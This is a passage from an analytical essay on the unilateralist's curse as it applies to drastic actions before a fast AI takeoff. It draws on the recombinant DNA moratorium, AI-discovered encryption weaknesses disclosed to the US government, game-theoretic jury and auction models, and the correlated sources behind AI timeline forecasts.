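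A vote compares much less favourably with the corrected threshold. If all five privately demand a larger margin before acting, they avoid most of the harmful steps without any delay, so a vote does better only if it takes less than about three weeks. All these limits shrink if the chance to act closes faster. Someone who expected a very fast takeoff might put the closing rate at 10% a day. At that rate, the vote would have to finish within about eight days to beat careless action and within about 17 hours to beat private caution.

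Private caution works this well only if everyone practises it, which is a lot to assume of people who may never have heard of the curse. A vote within a week would be better still. Votes are slow mostly because a group must first decide who belongs, how members will share secrets and what majority they need, but it can settle these questions in advance. If the emergency never comes, the group loses only the time it spent preparing.

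### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists organised a joint decision of this kind in the 1970s. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues, found he couldn't rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

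One scientist's caution was enough as long as few others could do the work. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed a much simpler method, which many laboratories could use, for joining DNA from different species and copying it in bacteria. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy asked Berg for help, and he met with a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

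In July, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer signed, so some of the people best placed to do the experiments were putting them off. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

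About 150 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. Most were molecular biologists, from the United States and about a dozen other countries, but a few lawyers and a group of journalists also attended. The scientists disagreed sharply for three days. The lawyers then described how much laboratories might have to pay if an experiment made someone ill, which many participants later remembered as a turning point. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone voted for it on the last morning. It replaced the moratorium with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. It advised against doing a few experiments at all. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed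 rules based on this approach in June 1976.

The whole process took 23 months, from the letter to the rules. At a closing rate of 10% a month, about nine in ten opportunities would have disappeared in that time. But Berg's group needed only three months to agree on the moratorium and publish it, and this smaller, reversible step protected everyone while the slower discussion went on. The moratorium did little more than delay scientists' work, since the experiments would be just as possible in 1976 as in 1974, whereas an AI company that stops for two years can't count on returning to the same position.

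The decision was also easier to enforce than a similar decision about AI would be. Much of the research depended on public grants, which the NIH could withhold from anyone who broke its rules. Cooperation weakened once the potential rewards grew. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing others to copy the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material.

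The people at Asilomar were experts, and many wanted to do the experiments themselves. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and people who lived near the laboratories had no say. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier work there while a board of local residents studied it. The city then let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. The residents had reached a reasoned decision on a technical question, and their answer was much the same as the scientists', but the process delayed the work by about seven months.

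Later research suggested that the experiments were far less dangerous than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. The moratorium probably delayed harmless work. That doesn't make it a mistake, given how little anyone knew in 1974, but it means Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can agree to stop than that stopping averted a disaster.

### AI-discovered weaknesses in encryption

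In 2026, AI companies faced much the same choice as the scientists with the airborne virus in Bostrom and colleagues' example. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One seriously weakened a new scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody in immediate danger.

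Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet today. Either company could have published its findings alone, but both reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, as Anthropic (2026) explained on 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

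VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were advancing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists eight large technology companies that backed the government's efforts the same day.

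So the public learned of the problem several months after the talks began, although VandeHei reports that even the companies had expected the warning to take longer. Outsiders can't tell how quickly the companies first told the government, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Restricting access was presumably much faster than agreeing on a warning, since each company could do it alone. As at Asilomar, a reversible measure kept the situation stable while a slower discussion continued.

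The episode also resembles what Critch predicted in 2022, in that companies showed an influential outsider a surprising ability, and the outsider acted on it. But the NSA was unusually easy to persuade, because it already cared about encryption and employed people who could understand the evidence. A regulator that was asked to halt AI development in general would have less expertise and face much more opposition.

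The government also asked the companies to pause AI-powered research on cryptography. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did so at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA is now considering further rules that would require researchers to have security clearances and let the agency see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to decide who sees what, and when.

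Very few people took part in these decisions. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, said very little, and that academic cryptographers mostly stayed silent. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American systems but also breaks other people's codes, so it may gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak publicly on its behalf.

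The secrecy made the warning harder to use. The government didn't name the affected systems, so experts tried to work them out. One saw the NSA's list of methods to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on a widely used type of encryption. Attackers could make the same inference. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that bitcoin plunged and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Soghoian mainly fears that panicked organisations will replace their encryption too hastily and break important systems.

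People disagree more about the pause in research than about the secrecy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to repair systems, but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer whose company sells encryption products, argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. A pause among American companies would then leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that an adversary may be about to find. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their joint statement, although both had already paused, if Reuters' sources are right.

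Two companies made such discoveries separately, which supports Goldwasser's view that others will follow. But a pause could still be worthwhile if it delays them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. Moving the world's computers to new encryption will take years, so even a few months' delay would protect some systems that would otherwise be exposed. The pause makes most sense for developing the known weaknesses into working attacks, since defenders already know they need to replace the encryption. It makes less sense for testing the post-quantum standards meant to replace it, because if those have a flaw too, it is much better to find it before everyone has moved.

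## Do careful actors correct for the curse on their own?

Votes, expiring vetoes and voluntary pauses are worth the effort of organising only if people who decide separately would decide badly. Some results in game theory suggest that sensible people would not simply act on their own opinion. If people already allow for the curse, a norm of holding back may add little or make them too timid.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* develops this argument using a model of juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, considered trials that require a unanimous jury to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent can prevent a conviction alone, just as a scientist who favours publishing a dangerous discovery can publish it alone. In both cases, the person's choice changes the outcome only if everyone else has chosen the other way.

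### Why following one's own impression is unstable

Suppose fifteen scientists share a secret, and any one of them can publish it. Publication is as likely to be good as bad. Each scientist has an impression of which it is, and each impression independently has a 75% chance of being right. Publishing when publication is bad would be as serious a mistake as staying silent when it is good. All fifteen want the best result, but they can't consult each other.

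Suppose that everyone follows their own impression. A scientist who favours publication can change the outcome only if the other fourteen stay silent, which they do only if they all think publication is bad. With one favourable impression and fourteen unfavourable ones, the chance that publication is good is about 1 in 1.6 million. The scientist should therefore stay silent, even without hearing from the others. So everyone following their own impression is not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

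But the other fourteen can reason the same way. If they all do, they will stay silent whatever they think of the paper, so their silence is no evidence about it. The scientist is back to a 75% chance that publication is good and should write the paper, so universal silence is not an equilibrium either.

A stable solution lies between the two. Suppose that people with an unfavourable impression never write the paper, and that people with a favourable one write it with probability s. With n people who are each right with probability p, any one of them stays silent with probability 1 − ps if publication is good and 1 − (1 − p)s if it is bad. For someone with a favourable impression, the odds that publication is good, supposing that all the others are silent, are

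[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − ps)/(1 − (1 − p)s)]^(n − 1).

If these odds are above 1, this person should certainly write the paper, and if they are below 1, certainly not. People will be willing to do it only some of the time if the odds are exactly 1, which gives

s = (K − 1)/(pK − (1 − p)), where K = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/(n − 1)).

For the fifteen scientists, K is about 1.08 and s is 14.5%, so a scientist who favours publication goes ahead about one time in seven. Each colleague's silence is therefore only slight evidence against publication. It lowers the odds in favour of publication by about 7.5%, but the silence of all fourteen colleagues lowers them from 3:1 to 1:1.

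The model has other equilibria, some of them bad. One is for everyone to always write the paper regardless of their impression, since nobody can improve matters by staying silent alone.

### How much the correction achieves

The table compares the mixed equilibrium with other ways in which the fifteen scientists could decide.

| How the fifteen decide | Chance of publishing when it is bad | Chance of not publishing when it is good |
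|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | almost zero |
| Each allows for the others (s = 14.5%) | 43% | 18% |
| One arbitrary member decides | 25% | 25% |
| The majority decides | 1.7% | 1.7% |

When each scientist allows for the others, the risk of harmful publication falls by more than half. But if good and bad papers are equally common, the fifteen careful scientists still decide wrongly 30% of the time, while any one of them deciding for the whole group would be wrong only 25% of the time. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends a majority vote.

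As a group of careful scientists grows, the chance of a harmful publication levels off at about 42%, whereas it approaches 100% if everyone follows their own impression. The limit depends on how well each person judges. It is 24% if each is right 90% of the time, and 56% if each is right only 60% of the time.

The balance of the errors also depends on how bad each one is. If publishing wrongly is twice as bad as staying silent wrongly, each of the fifteen should act on a favourable impression less than 6% of the time. The group then publishes 19% of harmful papers but fails to publish 52% of good ones. If publishing wrongly is more than three times as bad, nobody should publish on an impression that is right only 75% of the time, even without considering the others.

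Careful scientists do so badly here partly because each has only a yes or a no to go on. In practice, people can usually tell strong evidence from weak, so instead of going ahead at random one time in seven, a scientist can go ahead only when the evidence is unusually strong. The threshold in the 2016 paper works this way. For example, five people who are each right 84% of the time would take a harmful step 32% of the time in the yes-or-no equilibrium, but 8% of the time with the 2016 threshold.

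Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a more general result about actors who want the same things, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate. If they all use the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the expected result by changing strategy alone. Because the actors are interchangeable, a change by one of n actors has one-nth of the effect it would have if everyone made it, so if no change by the whole group would help, no change by one member would either.

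Well-meaning actors therefore have no reason to abandon the best shared strategy. But Armstrong also notes that a group could plausibly do better by giving its members different roles. The fifteen scientists, for example, would make fewer mistakes if fourteen of them left the decision to the fifteenth, though they would have to agree on who would decide.

When the best strategy involves acting at random, it also does little to discourage carelessness, because one actor can change their own probability of acting without changing the expected result. If one of the fifteen scientists always publishes on a favourable impression, the chance of harmful publication rises from 43% to 55%, but the chance of missing a good paper falls from 18% to 5%, and the two changes cancel out. So that scientist does no harm overall by ignoring the curse, as long as nobody else ignores it. If five of them do, the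 harmful paper appears 84% of the time. Even if the other ten knew about their careless colleagues and never published anything, the figure would still be 76%.

### Juries and auctions

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that real people could reason this well. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* answers with evidence about how people behave on juries and in auctions.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model of juries, when a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Because those votes would be evidence of guilt, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should sometimes vote to convict too. As a result, requiring unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

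Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants had to decide which of two jars the experimenters were using, with one jar standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each privately drew a ball whose colour pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. When conviction required a unanimous vote, the model predicts that a member of a three-person jury whose ball suggested innocence should still vote to convict 31% of the time. Participants did so a little over a third of the time. For six-person juries, the model predicts 65%, but participants voted this way slightly less than half the time.

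Many people therefore did think about what the others' votes would mean, even though this reasoning is indirect. But they didn't adjust enough when the group became larger. In the unilateralist's curse, the equivalent mistake is acting alone too often in groups of six. The juries also convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the prediction.

Real jurors can talk to each other before they vote. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that the model leaves out this deliberation, and that the voting rule wouldn't matter if jurors shared everything they knew beforehand. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication between jurors to such models and defends the unanimity rule. People considering a leak or a secret project may be unable to talk as freely, which makes the model without communication more relevant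 to them than to most juries.

The evidence from auctions is mixed too. In 2003, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter published a study of federal oil lease auctions, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes the companies' behaviour as "impressively rational". The petroleum engineers had claimed otherwise in 1971. Oil companies have good opportunities to learn, since they bid for many leases and find out by drilling how much oil they bought.

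People do worse in the laboratory, where one experiment isolates the step of reasoning they miss. Samuelson and Bazerman devised a game in which a buyer offers a price for a company whose value only the seller knows. The company is always worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller. The seller accepts only if the offer at least matches the company's value to the seller, so acceptance is a sign that the company is worth less than the buyer might have hoped.

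*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses three versions of this game that Holt and Sherman ran in 1994. In the first, the company was worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to the seller, with every value equally likely. The best offer was 3.00, but a buyer who ignored what the seller's acceptance reveals about the value would offer 3.56, and participants offered even more. In the second, the value lay between 0.50 and 1.00. The same mistake would lead a buyer to offer 0.81 when the best offer was 1.00, and participants offered even less. In the third, the value lay between 1.00 and 3.00. A buyer who made the mistake would still choose the best offer, 2.00, and participants offered close to that.

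The participants therefore made bad offers because they failed to consider what they could infer from the other side's decision, not simply because they were reckless or timid. This failure made some offers too high and others too low. Actors who act only on their own impression in a unilateralist situation make the same mistake.

### Experiments on the curse itself

Lewis and colleagues tested the unilateralist's curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and ran three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In every case, the people who could each impose an event on the group shared the group's goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

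People often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even if others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed events too often. The dislike of sole responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

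In one of the games, a prize was hidden in one of two boxes, A or B. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose to impose box B. Each member received a private clue pointing to one of the boxes and the probability that it was right, which ranged from 51% to 100%. Members had to decide how confident they would need to be before imposing box B.

In 2025, the programmer Kunal Baldava built a simulation of this game that uses simple formulas to approximate the participants' choices. According to Baldava's *Unilateralist*, people in a group of three playing for one cent required about 76% confidence on average, close to the equilibrium value of 75%. But for a group of forty, the formulas raise the average requirement to only 77%, while the equilibrium value is 96%. Raising the prize to a dollar adds about four percentage points, although the size of the prize does not affect the equilibrium.

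With these formulas and a one-cent prize, a group of three would wrongly open box B about 21% of the time when the prize was in box A. A group of forty would do so about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% if everyone used the equilibrium value. The players' habits would therefore work well in a group of three but very badly in a group of forty. The students in the 1983 coin auctions similarly neglected the number of rivals.

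### A single decision with no practice

Someone considering a drastic step before a fast takeoff is in a worse position than the oil companies or the players in these games, because they may face the choice only once and may never learn whether they were right.

The players also knew the size of their group, which a would-be unilateralist often has to guess. An employee may not know how many colleagues have seen the same evidence, and a company may not know how many rivals have found the same method. In the example of the fifteen scientists, suppose each believed that only three people knew the secret. They would each act on a favourable impression 70% of the time instead of 14.5%, and the harmful paper would appear in 94% of cases. If instead only three people knew, but each believed there were fifteen, they would fail to publish a good paper 71% of the time.

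Decisions about AI are also rarely simultaneous. An actor can see that others have not acted yet, and can wait to find out whether they will. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared simultaneous and sequential voting under both unanimity and majority rule, and found that people behaved quite differently in the two, although in theory the model's predictions about juries also hold when jurors vote one after another. Experiments with simultaneous choices are therefore an uncertain guide to how companies will act while watching each other for months.

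Having little time makes this reasoning harder to work through, and it may also weaken people's reluctance to be solely responsible. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, that reluctance held people back most in conditions like those facing the heads of the leading AI companies, who are few and know that the stakes are high. But an executive who expects a competitor to take the same step next month may feel much less responsible for taking it first. The experiments are even less reassuring about employees who could leak a secret, because there may be thousands of them.

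Actors who correct for the curse on their own therefore reduce the danger, but shared rules are still needed. In the example of the fifteen scientists, a majority vote would prevent nearly all of the harmful publications that remain when everyone reasons perfectly, and it requires much less of each person. Where a vote is impossible, Lewis and colleagues suggest limiting how many people can act. A company could do this by restricting access to a dangerous method before anyone has to decide whether to reveal it, which would work even if no employee had heard of the curse.

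## How independent are beliefs in a fast takeoff?

A majority vote protects the fifteen scientists only because they make different mistakes. If one of them misreads the evidence, most of the others will have read it correctly. But people judging how soon and how suddenly AI will take off often rely on the same forecasts, charts and small group of experts, so an error in one source misleads many of them at once. These correlated errors make the unilateralist's curse milder in one respect, but they weaken most of the remedies for it.

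### What changes when people share their errors

To allow for this in the 2016 model, we can split each person's error into a common part, such as the effect of a misleading chart that everyone has seen, and a private part, such as a slip in one person's reasoning. Each estimate of the step's value is then

V* + √ρ C + √(1 − ρ) E,

where C is the common error, the same for the whole group, and E is the private error, which differs from person to person. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation ρ is 0 if people share none of their error and 1 if they share all of it. The chance that at least one of N people wrongly favours a harmful step is

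1 − ∫ φ(c) F((−V* − √ρ c)/√(1 − ρ))^N dc,

where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c. The expression inside the integral is the earlier formula for a given common error, and the integral averages it over all the values that the common error could take.

ρ doesn't change the size of each person's total error, so one person deciding alone still has a 16% chance of taking a step worth −1. The results for five people are as follows.

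| Who favours the harmful step | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| A majority | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 10% | 16% |
| All five at once | 0.01% | 1.5% | 16% |

The first row shows that the size of the group matters less when its members think alike. With a correlation of 1, the five people act as one. Correlation makes a larger difference in bigger groups. In the earlier example of a thousand employees who could each leak a method, with a leak worth −3, the chance that someone leaks it falls from 74% if their judgments are independent to 17% if the correlation is 0.5.

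The next two rows show that voting helps less when errors are correlated. With independent errors, a vote cuts the risk from 58% to 3%, but with a correlation of 0.5 it only cuts it from 41% to 11%. Adding voters hardly helps, because a vote cancels out only their private errors. Even a million voters would approve the harmful step 8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote tends to reduce bias in the group only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

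Correlated errors also make it less useful to ask an adviser. If an actor wrongly favours the step worth −1, an adviser with independent errors would agree 16% of the time. If the adviser's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the actor's, that rises to 39%.

We can express the loss as a number of independent opinions. The average of n estimates is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

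independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five people are worth 1.7 independent opinions, and a hundred are worth just under two. Consulting five more people from the same circle would raise the first figure only from 1.7 to 1.8. Consulting a single outsider, equally well informed but with wholly independent errors, would raise it to 2.7. An actor who wants to check a drastic decision should therefore look for someone who uses different sources, even if a dozen close colleagues are easier to reach.

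### When everyone leans the same way

Shared errors also make it more likely that several actors move at once. In the example with closing rates, five actors separately misjudged how fast their opportunity was disappearing, and there was a 42% chance that at least one would wrongly act. If all five took the closing rate from the same forecast, that chance would fall to 10%, but whenever one wrongly acted, all five would.

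The harm a second actor adds by taking the same step depends on the step. A second leak of the same secret adds little harm, but a second company that abandons its safety tests to win a race adds a great deal, as does a second government that attacks a rival's data centres.

A lasting bias is worse still. Suppose a popular forecast makes everybody overestimate the value of acting by 1, on top of their independent errors. The step worth −1 now looks neutral on average, so each of the five has an even chance of favouring it. At least one favours it in 97% of cases, and at least two in 81%. A majority vote would approve it half the time.

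Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how much people's errors about takeoff overlap. Nobody can measure that directly until a takeoff happens or fails to happen, but we can look at where the beliefs come from.

### The common inputs

Many recent forecasts use data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and people extrapolate this trend to estimate when AI will be able to do months of research on its own. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR's time-horizon estimates have featured prominently in such forecasts, including those behind *AI 2027*.

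*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and then quickly surpasses humans. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Another author, the forecaster Eli Lifland, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. So readers who adopted its dates were largely adopting one person's judgment, even though several people had worked on the scenario.

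The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount. The first reason the update lists is a switch to a new version of METR's time-horizon data. If both forecasters moved because their data changed, they may both be right to do so, but their agreement adds little evidence beyond the data.

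METR (2026) itself warned, in a note on the limitations of time horizons, that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to exactly how the growth of the horizon will speed up, and that there is little data on this. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the leading models of 2025 were improving mainly on tasks that take humans one to four hours, and that METR's set contained only 14 of these. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were closer to real work. If METR's chart exaggerates how fast AI is becoming useful, everyone who relies on it will tend to expect a takeoff too early.

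*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's mid-2026 revision, gives an example of a shared error. The earlier model had ignored the time needed to retrain an AI after discovering a better training method, and correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Anyone who had taken takeoff speeds from that model had inherited the mistake, however carefully they had thought about everything else. The update adds that there may be similar problems not yet discovered.

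The same update made the project less dependent on METR's horizons by adding two other methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and the other extrapolates the companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently". The revenue figures are separate evidence, but the same few people chose the assumptions for all three methods. They acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

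The method based on programmers' speed also depends on other people's opinions. One of its inputs is a survey in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much AI speeds up their work. After some adjustment, the survey suggested that the gain was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought the growth was slower. This was a sensible way to make one forecast more accurate, but someone who then averaged Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's would count part of Lifland's opinion twice.

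### Deference to a few people

Sam Clarke (2022) described this double counting in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's dates for advanced AI as independent impressions when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", and worried that this would make them overconfident.

In a survey that October, Clarke and McCaffary asked 91 users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most (*Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who was also at Open Philanthropy.

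Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. The overlap may be greater than this grouping suggests, since some of the less popular people on the list probably deferred to the more popular ones. Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence. One reader suggested that people dislike admitting, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own.

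The survey was small, its respondents volunteered, and it took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whom people follow now. Some of the sources have since become more closely connected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra revised a set of January forecasts after new time-horizon results and mentioned joining METR. Cotra and METR's chart therefore overlap as sources, though someone who consults both may feel they have checked two separate ones.

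A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* explained why this matters for drastic steps. Suppose 90% of a population take their opinion on a topic from one guru. A simple count would show overwhelming support for acting on that opinion, and the other 10% would look like unilateralists. But if the dissenters follow many different teachers and have all concluded that the guru is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence than the majority's.

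If a step is as likely to be good as bad, and one person who judges correctly 84% of the time favours it, the odds that it is good are about 5 to 1. If three such people reach the same conclusion independently, the odds are about 149 to 1. If two of them merely copied the third, the odds are still about 5 to 1, and more copiers would not change them. Agreement among people who follow one authority therefore counts as little more than one opinion, unless they checked the authority's reasoning and would have said so if they had found a mistake.

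### Selection and money

People can share a bias without copying anyone. Suppose everybody estimates the danger of a fast takeoff independently, with errors that follow a bell curve, and only those whose estimates are at least one standard deviation too high go to work on the problem. The average estimate in the field would then be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Its members could honestly compare their estimates and find that they all agreed, because people with lower estimates would be working elsewhere.

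Real selection is less strict, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found signs of it. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Participants from the leading companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join those companies, and that staff there regularly discuss the subject internally, with their leaders' encouragement.

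Academics face pressure in the other direction. One participant in the same study said that an academic who talked about an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another thought a researcher could lose funding for it. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. So academics' doubts may be correlated too, and an actor can't correct for groupthink in the companies just by adopting academics' views.

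More sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that AI companies depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Investors also read the same charts as everyone else. *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who extended METR's trend in January 2026 and concluded that by 2034 AI agents would do work that takes an expert a year. The post argues that the chart has probably attracted more investment in AI. If so, belief in rapid progress helps to fund it, which makes it harder still to tell a good forecast from a popular one.

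Open Philanthropy was a major funder of AI safety research and employed two of the people whom forum users most often deferred to. Applicants for its grants had a practical reason to learn its staff's views. The deference survey included no question about whether this affected anyone's forecast, so the influence of funding is plausible but unconfirmed.

### What the surveys found

Most surveys ask when AI will reach a given level, not how quickly it will advance after that. Someone could expect human-level AI by 2030 and still expect a gradual takeoff. But beliefs about timing and speed often depend on the same assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development.

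In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. Of the groups surveyed, they are the closest to the people in this debate. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them between 2027 and 2045.

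Other groups expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a large panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in general forecasting, gave 2047. The safety leaders gave an earlier date even though their definition of AGI was harder to meet in one respect, since it included most physical jobs and the panel's covered only non-physical work. It was easier to meet in another, because it required AGI only to be feasible, while the panel's required it to be on sale.

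Close agreement within a group is weak evidence that the group is right. In the model, the spread of opinion within a group depends only on the private errors, because the common error moves everyone by the same amount. The middle half of the safety leaders' answers spans five years, but their median is 17 years earlier than the experts'. Unless the definitions explain most of that gap, at least one of the two groups is making a large common error.

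A reader of the safety leaders' survey objected that the organisers had invited people who mostly shared one outlook and had given them memos by prominent community members. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the group held a wide range of views. Another reader pointed out that people who think AGI is distant are less likely to become safety leaders. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers produced a far wider spread of forecasts. One reader estimated that the middle half of their dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

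Beliefs about AI also cluster. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two common outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that we can always switch it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People with the second expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Safety researchers were more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.6 against 2.4 on a five-point scale. However, safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

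The interviews by Field and colleagues dealt more directly with takeoff. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants generally said that their colleagues thought as they did. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. But the pattern is what we would expect if people's views depend partly on where they work.

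In a small study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Such an acceleration would be dramatic, but progress would still be much slower than in the fast takeoff discussed here.

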